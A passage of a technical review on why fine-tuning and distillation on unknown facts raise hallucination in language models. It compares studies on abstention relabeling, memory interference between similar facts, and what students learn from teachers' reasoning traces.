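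In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the MaybeKnown training on two newer models. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for LLaMA3-8B, but the gain was less stable than with PaLM 2-S. After 25 passes, Qwen2-7B was at 30.5%, almost back where it started. About 9% of Qwen2-7B's HighlyKnown facts fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown after the training, compared with 1% for LLaMA3-8B. Measurement noise doesn't explain the 9%, because no HighlyKnown fact fell that far when Li and colleagues tested a model twice without training it in between. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model forget some facts even when the training set contains no Unknown examples. Li and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and used a much higher learning rate, which may account for some of the difference from PaLM 2-S.

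### Lost accuracy is not readiness to assert

The main experiments cannot show that a model trained on unknown facts learns to make things up, because every training response in them is an answer. When half of the training set was Unknown, the model answered 100% of the test questions, both at the early stop and at convergence. Its answer rate was already at the maximum, so training could only change how often the answers were right.

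Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, which they define narrowly to cover only facts the model had stored. A model that always answers makes 3,462 unsupported assertions on the 3,462 test questions that were Unknown to PaLM 2-S, whether training stops early or continues to convergence. The model trained only on Unknown examples answered 3.2% of these questions correctly at convergence, up from 0.6% at early stopping. Its accuracy fell on questions whose answers it had stored before fine-tuning.

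The model may have forgotten some of those facts. Gekhman and colleagues note that a model might fail on a question because it has forgotten the answer or because it still holds the answer but gives a different one, and they count both cases together. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates their setup and treats the whole effect as forgetting, which the next section discusses.

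Gekhman and colleagues offer one result as evidence for a learned habit. They tested the models on seven kinds of fact that were missing from the training data, such as who founded a company or who wrote a book. Learning Unknown examples lowered accuracy there too. The coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown examples, and the largest drop was about 6 points instead of 14. Training on where places are located could make a model worse at naming founders. They infer that the model had probably learned to produce answers without grounding them in what it knows. That fits the third premise, but general damage to the model's memory would also lower accuracy on unrelated questions, and would lower it less the further those questions were from the training data.

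### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

One later experiment in the study does let the readiness to assert vary. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Known and half Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". They report accuracy only on the questions that the model chose to answer. Multiplying by the share it answered gives the following percentages of all test questions:

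| Label on the Unknown half | Measured at | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the early stop, relabeling removed about five wrong answers for every right one. Accuracy on the answered questions was 61.8% at both points, so by that measure the decline that came with learning true answers to Unknown questions disappeared, although the model came to answer slightly fewer questions.

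The model also abstained more than it needed to. At the early stop, it abstained on 41% of the test questions, but only 33% were Unknown to it, so at least 8 percentage points of the abstentions were on questions it could sometimes have answered. Many of these were probably WeaklyKnown, where abstaining is often the better choice.

The model had learned few of the Unknown examples by the early stop when they carried true answers. But when they all carried the same response, it had learned by a similar stage to give that response to a large share of new questions. Learning what kind of response to give is much easier than learning thousands of separate facts. In distillation, a small model may therefore copy its teacher's way of responding before it learns the teacher's facts.

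However, the relabeled set contained 3,071 examples of abstaining, while the original contained none. Training on that many abstentions might make a model abstain more often, whichever questions they were attached to. Kang's team ran a control that settles whether the choice of questions matters.

### Unfamiliar questions draw the response that unfamiliar examples carried

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from what a model can do about a training example that it cannot answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what responses to such examples tend to look like. They call the pattern of responses that does this best a "blind guess":

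$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{i \in U} \ell(g, s_i)$$

Here the guess $g$ is a probability distribution over responses that does not depend on the question, $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the response or reward attached to example $i$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. In SFT, the loss is lowest when the guess matches how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. This is the averaging result with all the questions the model cannot answer pooled into one group. Under the hypothesis, the model also uses this guess for new unfamiliar questions, which the averaging proof does not cover.

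Kang and colleagues tested it first on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the correct letters were spread evenly in both halves. In the other, the target for every unfamiliar example was B or C, in equal shares. If a model knows nothing about the unfamiliar questions, the lowest loss it can reach per question is ln 4, or 1.39, on the even data and ln 2, or 0.69, on the skewed data, where it can favor B and C.

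Both models mostly chose the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly distributed letters moved toward giving each letter a quarter of the probability, and the model trained on skewed letters moved toward splitting the probability equally between B and C. The skewed model had therefore learned a pattern of guessing that it applied only to questions it could not answer, including new ones.

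The more relevant test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of the same data:

| Training labels | Behavior as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | Abstention does not vary with familiarity |

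The random labels provide the missing control, because both relabeled sets contained the same number of abstentions, but only the model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions learned to abstain when it lacked the answer. Llama 2 7B must also have met Schulman's condition that a model have some internal sign of what it knows, since it treated familiar and unfamiliar test questions differently.

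The random condition also resembles copying a teacher. A teacher abstains when it doesn't know the answer. If its gaps were unrelated to the student's, its abstentions would be random with respect to what the student knows, and the student would learn to abstain at a fixed rate. In practice the gaps overlap because obscure facts are hard for both models, so a teacher's abstentions should be somewhat more useful than random ones. But a filter that keeps only correct answers removes those abstentions, leaving the student with data like the first row of the table.

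Kang and colleagues give the rates for these SFT results only in charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they repeat the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B and find the same pattern.

### Changing the reward instead of the label

The same fallback appeared in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining lost 3 points under one scheme and none under the other. A random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average, which is better than losing 3 but worse than losing nothing. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed more and more under the first scheme and abstained more and more under the second. Kang and colleagues had already trained these models to abstain 40% or 50% of the time, which gave them the head start that Schulman and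 Goldberg recommend.

Longer answers need a different approach, since the model may know only six of the ten facts in a biography. Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a second network that scores each response, and trained it to add 2 points for each true fact and subtract 3 for each false one. They trained one reward model on text written by GPT-3.5 and another on text written by Llama 2 7B, the base model they were training. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text scored unfamiliar claims far too high, probably because GPT-3.5 often knew things that Llama did not, so many of the unfamiliar claims in its text were true. Llama's own unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and the reward model trained on them learned to give such claims lower scores.

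| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Wikipedia sentences | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then reward model built from GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then reward model built from Llama's text | 64% | 80% |

SFT taught the model to write at a certain level of detail, and it wrote with about that much detail whether or not it knew the subject. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, it described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the more conservative reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. In the same work, training on a better-informed model's text also misled a network that judged text, rather than writing it, about unfamiliar claims.

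### What the relabeling leaves open

"Unfamiliar" is a broader category in this study than "Unknown" is in SliCK. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got at least 7 of 12 sampled answers wrong, so the model could have been right up to five times. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Many unfamiliar examples therefore involve facts that count as stored under the definition used here, and a model that abstains on all of them gives up some correct answers.

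Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best describes entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that training a model to refuse worked much less well on questions where its false answers drew on what it knew about the subject. The model refused only 33% of such test questions. A student model that knows a good deal about a famous physicist may not detect that it doesn't know who his thesis adviser was.

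All three TriviaQA sets also include unfamiliar questions, so there is no comparison with a model trained without them. A model trained only on familiar questions with true answers would never see an abstention either, and it might answer unfamiliar questions as readily as a model trained on true answers to both kinds. The experiments show that the labels on unfamiliar examples can control how a model responds, but not that including those examples with true answers makes a model more likely to assert an answer than leaving them out.

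*R-Tuning* (2023), an earlier study of training models to refuse, comes closer to a before-and-after measurement. It gave three models questions that have no answer, because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts, and told the models to refuse such questions. On FalseQA, one of its three question sets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate of OpenLLaMA-3B from 10% to 2% and that of LLaMA-13B from 24% to 6%, but raised that of LLaMA-7B from 9% to 18%. The other two sets show the same split between models. Ordinary fine-tuning thus made two of the three models more likely to answer, though there was little room for an increase because the models already answered at least 72% of the questions in each set before any fine-tuning. This is indirect evidence about unknown facts, since a trick question differs from a question about an obscure town.

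### From short answers to reasoning traces

A short answer usually consists of one claim, while a reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens and mention an unknown fact once, as a step toward something else. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied an intermediate case, fine-tuning on short step-by-step answers. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them before the fine-tuning. When asked which broad field Darreus Hsiao's degree belongs to, for example, the model had to write that Hsiao studied dentistry, that dentistry belongs to medicine, and that the answer is medicine. If the model had never learned about Hsiao, the first step stated an unknown fact and the rest followed from it, much as in a teacher's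 trace.

Filling one reasoning task in the fine-tuning data with people the model did not know lowered its accuracy on every group of test questions, all of which concerned facts it knew. Accuracy fell most on that same task, and it fell more on plain factual questions, including real ones from Wikidata, than on the other reasoning tasks. Training on unknown facts inside worked answers can therefore make a model worse at directly recalling facts it knows.

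Dang and colleagues traced the spread to shared wording. They rewrote the reasoning tasks to vary wording and meaning separately and measured the drop in accuracy on each version.

| Test task compared with the training task | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
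| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

If that holds for real traces, training on a long proof should barely change how a student answers "Where was she born?", while training on a trace that recites places and dates should change it more. The mix of known and unknown facts also matters. In a separate experiment with plain questions, a small number of unknown examples did much more harm when the model saw no known examples of the same kind of fact. Traces that mix the two would therefore do less harm than the worst cases.

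These drops appeared after only three passes, which makes early stopping less reassuring. Dang and colleagues replaced known examples with unknown ones, so the drops partly reflect the loss of useful practice as well as harm from the unknown examples. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they measure accuracy on stored facts, not abstention.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer text by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. By their test, the base model could reliably recall only 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge. After ordinary SFT, Wikipedia supported 36% of the checkable claims in the model's biographies. When they removed the claims that the model could not recall from the training data, the figure rose to 56%, but the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. The rewriting step could turn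 a training response into a refusal if too little of it remained, which may explain the new refusals. A method that instead cut claims to which the model gave a low probability raised the supported share to 45% with only 3 refusals. Training on unknown claims inside long responses therefore seems to increase false statements even when the model's willingness to answer hardly changes.

Applying these results to DeepSeek's students requires some guesswork about what they learn from. Kang and colleagues sorted examples by whether the model could answer the question. A student might be able to solve most of a mathematics problem but not know one fact that the teacher's trace mentions. The short-answer experiments do not show whether the student would then learn to guess at that step. Their remedy also does not carry over directly, because the relabeled examples taught models only to give up on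 the whole question. A trace can express doubt about a single step and continue, for example by saying that the county is uncertain and trying another route.

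## Learned habit or damaged memory

Fine-tuning can make a model state more falsehoods in two ways. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has stored the fact, as in the imitation argument, or training may damage its memory of facts it had stored. Counting errors is not enough to distinguish the two.

Suppose a model has stored the answers to 40 of 100 questions. It gets those 40 right, guesses wrongly on 30 others and abstains on the rest.

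| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After learning to answer more readily | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| After losing ten stored facts | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Both changes add ten wrong answers, but the habit adds them on questions the model could never answer, while the damage adds them on questions it used to get right. The two explanations also imply different results if developers changed the training.

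| Measurement | Learned habit | Damaged memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on stored facts | Accuracy holds if the model still recalls what it can | Accuracy falls, most for weakly held facts |
| Questions on facts never stored | More flat wrong answers | Little change |
| Abstention rate | Falls | Steady, or higher if the model notices the loss |
| Training that keeps new facts from being stored | Habit remains | Damage largely disappears |

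The first row depends on how severe the habit is. A mildly affected model stops abstaining but still recalls the facts it has stored. A severely affected model guesses even when it could have recalled the answer, so its accuracy on stored facts falls, as it would if its memory were damaged.

### Invented towns and real cities

The strongest evidence for damage comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan, Zorik Gekhman and others, which repeats Gekhman's 2024 design on newer models. The team trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Within one or two passes through the training data, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the test questions correctly. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the training set contained only known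 facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell further, from about 64% to 43%, as the model learned the unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The model might have copied the habit of always answering, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To distinguish these, they invented places and assigned each a real country. In one condition, the names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they were arbitrary codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". The model was always asked which country a place is in, and it learned every invented fact in both conditions.

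Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used city-like names and by about 4 when they used codes. Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with pieces of a code. Before training the model on 10,000 facts of each kind, they measured how closely its internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities.

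| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made little difference. With a million facts, city-like names led to a drop of 38 to 41 points whether Kaplan and colleagues paired them with real countries, invented countries or codes.

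These results are evidence against the severe form of the habit. Every example in every condition rewarded the model for answering a question it could not have answered before. If that practice had caused it to fail on Milan, codes should have done about as much harm as names. A simple shortage of space doesn't fit the results any better, because a million codes take up space too.

The mild form of the habit remains untested. Kaplan and colleagues share Gekhman's narrow definition of hallucination, so they tested the model only on questions it had known well. Their test cannot show whether the model became much readier to name a country for an unfamiliar village.

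### How one fact overwrites another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple model of storage in which all facts share one matrix. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each country $y$ has an answer vector $u_y$. With $f(x)$ as the country stored for $x$, the memory and the score it gives each country are

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

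The model answers with the highest-scoring country. If all keys were at right angles, each fact could be read without disturbance from the rest. Real keys overlap, so a change to one fact leaks into others. A training step on a new place $x_j$ with country $a_j$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

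where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first product depends on the answers and the second on how much the two places' keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises Greece's score for Milan. If, say, Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan and each such fact moves the gap by 0.1 times the overlap, then 29 facts with an overlap of 0.7 are enough to make Greece win. With an overlap of 0.1 it would take just over 200.

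In practice the new facts point to many countries and their pushes partly cancel. What is left grows with the accumulated squared overlap, $S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$, and the old fact becomes safer as the following ratio rises:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}$$

Here $m_h$ is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. More new facts, or more similar ones, make forgetting more likely, and a larger lead makes it less likely. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, where the right answer's lead was presumably small.

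The formula ranks conditions better than it predicts the size of the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only the ranking. Based on the similarities in the table, a million codes would accumulate at least 20 times as much squared overlap as 10,000 city-like names, yet the codes caused a loss of about 4 points and the names a loss of 10.3. Some of the measured similarity may be common to all inputs and harmless.

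Measurements of the model's internal representations support the general picture. In the first pass, while the model was learning the format, its representations of real places shifted by about 5% whether it trained on city-like names or codes. The shift then grew to about 11% with city-like names but stayed at 5% with codes.

### Freezing layers and self-distillation

If storing new facts causes the damage, keeping the model from storing them should prevent the damage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by updating only some of the parameters. Attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and hold much of what a model recalls. The table also includes self-distillation, which lets the model store new facts but limits their effect on old ones.

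| What training changed | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, known facts only | none given | 95.8% |

Attention-only training still taught the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training questions. This result is less clear because a claim in an appendix contradicts the table for the 1.5B model. According to the appendix, updating the whole attention block is not enough, and only a single part of it may change.

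The attention-only run is also close to imitation without learning. The model was trained to answer 8,000 questions it could not answer beforehand, and it stored about 1% of the answers. Kaplan and colleagues do not report how it responded to the rest. If it named a place or a language each time, as its training examples did, then freezing prevented the damage to its memory but not the unsupported assertions.

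Self-distillation first trains the model on known facts for one pass and saves a frozen copy. Training then continues on known and unknown facts together, with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The added term penalizes the model for moving its next-token probabilities away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls how strongly. The teacher here is an earlier version of the same model, so it contains no knowledge the student lacks. Methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs did less well, reaching at most 83.4% on known test facts. The penalty needs to cover only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position. In the 10,000-name experiment, that version cut the loss on real places from about 10 points to 3, while applying the penalty to 76 random tokens gave no improvement.

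Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction data written by a stronger model. This is the paper's closest experiment to ordinary distillation. Under standard SFT, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% by the third pass, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss under standard SFT was about six correct answers. DeepSeek's two or three passes would have ended before the decline in this run.

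Self-distillation would not obviously remove a habit of answering, because the penalty keeps the model close to the behavior of a frozen copy that has already gone through a pass of answering every question. Anchoring a student to a version of itself that abstained might preserve the abstentions, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Facts the model still has but fails to recall

A model may still store a fact even when it wrongly answers a question it used to get right. Dang and colleagues, whose invented biographies supplied the step-by-step answers discussed above, offer evidence that much of this knowledge survives.

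Dang and colleagues separated their data into four types of fact, such as birth year or university, and several types of task. The model had to answer direct questions, reason from one person's details, compare two people, or apply an invented rule, such as multiplying the digits of a birth year. Each experiment replaced the known people with unknown ones in only one type of fact or task, so that the researchers could see which types of fact and task this harmed.

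For direct questions, the loss of accuracy was mostly limited to the question type trained on unknown people. When all the training examples of one type concerned unknown people, accuracy on that type fell from 54% to 25% on average. Accuracy on the other three types, for which training still used known people, fell by only about 1.5 points. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell by 3.5 points from 19.9%. The drop could be larger on reasoning tasks. Accuracy on working out the tenth anniversary of a person's death fell from 67.7% to 9.1% when the training examples for that task concerned unknown people.

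Dang and colleagues then measured the model's attention to the person's name just before it stated the fact. Attention is the weight the network gives each earlier word when computing the next one. Training on known people raised the weight on the name, while training on unknown people lowered it, along with accuracy. A model that gives too little weight to "Darreus Hsiao" has to answer from the rest of the question, which shows only that someone studied something.

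To test whether attention was the cause, they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before training. This recovered much of the lost accuracy on the affected type and on the Wikidata questions. On the Wikidata questions, however, attention to the name fell further even as accuracy improved, so reduced attention to the name can be only part of the explanation.

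A method called KnownPatch restored performance most fully. It trains a model on unknown people first and finishes with known people, who made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on direct questions came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and was slightly higher on the Wikidata questions. The same examples in shuffled order helped less. Accuracy also recovered considerably for types of fact that the final examples left out.

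None of the people in the test appeared in those final examples, so the model cannot have relearned their details. Most of the facts must still have been in the model, and training on unknown people had made them harder to recall. Kaplan and colleagues also note that some of the errors they measure may reflect worse recall instead of erased knowledge.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They prove that training on poorly stored facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the specific fact. This learned habit looks like memory loss from the outside. It could also weaken abstention, because a model that neglects the name has less information about whether the person is familiar. Dang and colleagues tested the model only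 on people it knew, so their results don't show whether abstention weakens in this way.

Dang and colleagues found that shared wording spreads the harm between tasks, but it can't explain the gap between Bergadena and the codes, because those questions were worded identically. Similar names seem to matter as well as similar phrasing. Practice also matters. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model had right before fine-tuning. Pairs in the training data were 90% less likely to degrade than pairs outside it. Traces that are mostly mathematics and code give a student little practice at recalling places and people.

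### Answers that spread between questions

A model can also give a false answer because it learned that answer for a different question. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a single training step on one question changes the probabilities of responses to another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, splits this influence into three factors:

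$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The model trains on question $x_u$ with response $y_u$, and the left side is the resulting change in the model's prediction for another question $x_o$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training response. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the two questions affect the parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the probabilities having to sum to one. For example, in image recognition, training on a handwritten 4 also makes the model slightly more likely to classify a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

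Ren and Sutherland studied the same effect in language models. For a given training question, they tracked the probability of the right response, of rephrasings, of scrambled text, and of the response to a different training question. Scrambled text quickly became less likely, but the response to the other question kept becoming more likely, although the model had never seen it paired with this question. They propose that this may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B.

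They call the explanation hypothetical. They tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and a response can become many times more probable and still be too unlikely to appear. The mathematics still resembles that of the associative memory, since both multiply the error on a new example by that example's similarity to something else. But Kaplan and colleagues study a stored answer that stops being the model's top choice, whereas a borrowed answer can also appear where the model had no stored answer.

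Through borrowing, a student could therefore pick up a readiness to assert from its teacher's traces and apply it to new questions, as the third premise of the imitation argument requires. If the training responses to similar questions all name a county, the student becomes more likely to name a county for an unfamiliar town and less likely to abstain. It would borrow "I don't know" in the same way if the training data contained it. Researchers could check for borrowing by searching a student's false answers for names and phrases from its training traces.

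### How much of the imitation argument survives

The findings on damaged memory remove some of the evidence for imitation. Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy fall on kinds of fact that were missing from the training data, and took this as a sign of a learned habit. Interference and poorer recall now explain most of that fall with fewer assumptions.

Interference with stored facts does not explain confident answers to questions the model could never answer, because there was no fact to damage. It also does not explain why Kang and colleagues found that abstention on new unfamiliar questions depended on which training questions were labelled "I don't know". *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) still describes training a model to imitate targets beyond its reliable knowledge as a source of hallucination after SFT. Such imitation and interference can both cause hallucination in the same model.

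Damage can also turn right answers into wrong ones, but it can't add more wrong answers than the model originally had right answers. DeepSeek's students with 8 to 32 billion parameters started from models that got fewer than 10% of SimpleQA questions right, so lost facts alone could not raise their share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Part of any larger rise would have to come from questions on which the model used to abstain.

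Fewer abstentions would not prove imitation either, since training can damage a model's ability to abstain as well as its memory of facts. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct often admitted ignorance about unknown facts, but answered assertively about them after conventional fine-tuning on new facts. It attributes the change to shifts in the internal activations that supported the earlier behavior. If that is right, the model lost a learned habit of abstaining rather than copying a teacher's confidence. Either process would lower abstention on unfamiliar questions, so telling them apart requires changing the training responses while keeping the questions the same, as Kang and colleagues did.

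No study discussed here clearly measures both lost facts and lost abstentions in one model. Kaplan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues test stored facts without counting abstentions, and the *SEAT* result concerns abstention on unknown facts. *InstructReplay* (2026) measures forgetting as the average decline on five benchmarks of general ability, which does not distinguish between the two losses. A direct test would start with a student that sometimes abstains, sort its questions with SliCK, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each category before and after training on a teacher's traces. Adding a KnownPatch stage at the end would show how many of the apparently lost facts the student still had.

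## What a reasoning trace passes on

The fine-tuning experiments gave models unknown facts on purpose, sometimes in every training example. The first premise of the imitation argument is that a teacher's reasoning traces do the same by accident. The main objection is that developers collect traces mostly for mathematics and code. If those traces contain hardly any facts that the student lacks, the student has little to imitate.

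### How many facts the traces contain

DeepSeek sorts the training data for its R1 students by subject. The token shares below are calculated from the number of examples and their average length.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
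| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

The open collections contain even less general material. OpenThoughts3, the 2025 version of OpenThoughts, has about 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. s1K has only 1,000 examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Most are mathematics, with some physics, biology and other sciences.

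These descriptions don't count factual claims, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The objection looks strong for s1K and OpenThoughts3. It is weaker for DeepSeek's data. General examples are a small share of that very large set, but there are still 29 times as many of them as questions in each of Gekhman and colleagues' training sets. If one in ten stated a fact that the student lacked, the student would see almost 18,000 such examples, about three times the size of each of those sets.

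One in ten is a guess, but a reasonable one. In the volunteers' conversations that Becker and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B could not reliably recall 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge. DeepSeek's general examples are probably more like those conversations than like proofs, although some, such as translations and stories, make few claims about the world. DeepSeek's smallest student has 1.5 billion parameters and would presumably recall less than Qwen3-4B.

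Mathematics and code also require some memory. A student that half remembers a formula can often check it on small cases, but it cannot work out the name of a setting in a rarely used programming library, because the name is arbitrary. Traces about code may therefore contain many small facts that the student has never stored. If Dang and colleagues are right that the effects of unknown facts spread mainly between similarly worded tasks, though, these traces would be unlikely to teach the student to state false birthplaces, and the 6% of tokens in general examples would matter more for factual questions than the other 94%.

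The first premise therefore probably holds for a minority of examples in a broad set like DeepSeek's, and for very few in a set of competition mathematics. A researcher could measure this by extracting the factual claims from a set of traces, turning each into a question, and sorting the questions with SliCK for a particular student.

### Why reasoning transfers more easily than facts

A student might still learn the facts in a teacher's output. The most detailed comparison of what students gain comes from a slightly different kind of distillation. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied distillation during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict the next word on a smaller, better selected body of text. Their student was OLMo-2, an open model with 1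 billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 60 billion more, drawn from web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions.

One version of the student learned from the text alone. Others also learned to match a larger teacher's next-word probabilities, with equal weight on the text and the teacher. The teachers were fine-tuned OLMo-2 models. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the other three tests consist of factual questions. Scores are in percent.

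| Student | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 3.2 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| Text alone | 40.4 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Text and 7-billion teacher | 57.8 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| Text and 13-billion teacher | 52.7 | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 |

With the smaller of these teachers, the student gained 17 points more in mathematics than it did from text alone. On TriviaQA it gained 1.4 points, compared with 4.2 from text alone, and the difference on the other two factual tests was under one point. Distillation slowed the learning of facts but didn't erase them, since every distilled student in the table still scored above its starting point. Both teachers did better than the student on factual recall, so the shortfall wasn't due to the teachers lacking the knowledge.

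He and colleagues trace the result to the teacher's confidence. They sorted factual questions into five groups by how widely the 7-billion-parameter teacher spread its probability over possible first words of the answer. By the end of pre-training, the student's top choice was right for 67% of questions in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where it was least certain. The teacher therefore gave weak guidance on most of the facts the student still had to learn. It was much more certain of the next word in mathematics and instruction data.

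The training objective turns this uncertainty into slower learning. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that student and teacher give the right answer. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, the upward push on the right answer is

$$g_{\text{text}} = 1 - p_S, \qquad g_{\text{distill}} = (1-\alpha)(1-p_S) + \alpha\,(p_T - p_S)$$

This leaves out a temperature setting that flattens both distributions. Suppose the student assigns the right answer a probability of 2% and the weight is one half. Training on the text alone pushes the student toward that answer with a strength of 0.98. The combined push is 0.93 if the teacher assigns the answer 90%, and 0.53 if the teacher assigns it 10%. If the student is more confident of the right answer than the teacher, the second term becomes negative and pushes the student's probability for that answer down.

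SFT on a reasoning trace removes this brake because the target is whatever word the teacher wrote. The push on that word is $1 - p_S$ whether the teacher gave it a probability of 90% or 10%. A student trained on traces could therefore learn uncertain facts faster than the students in this experiment, and would learn the teacher's mistakes at the same rate. A variation tested by He and colleagues supports this reading. Their method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 20% of words where the teacher is most certain, and on the text for the rest. When they replaced those probabilities with the teacher's single top choice, average factual recall rose by 1.3 points and average reasoning fell by 6.4.

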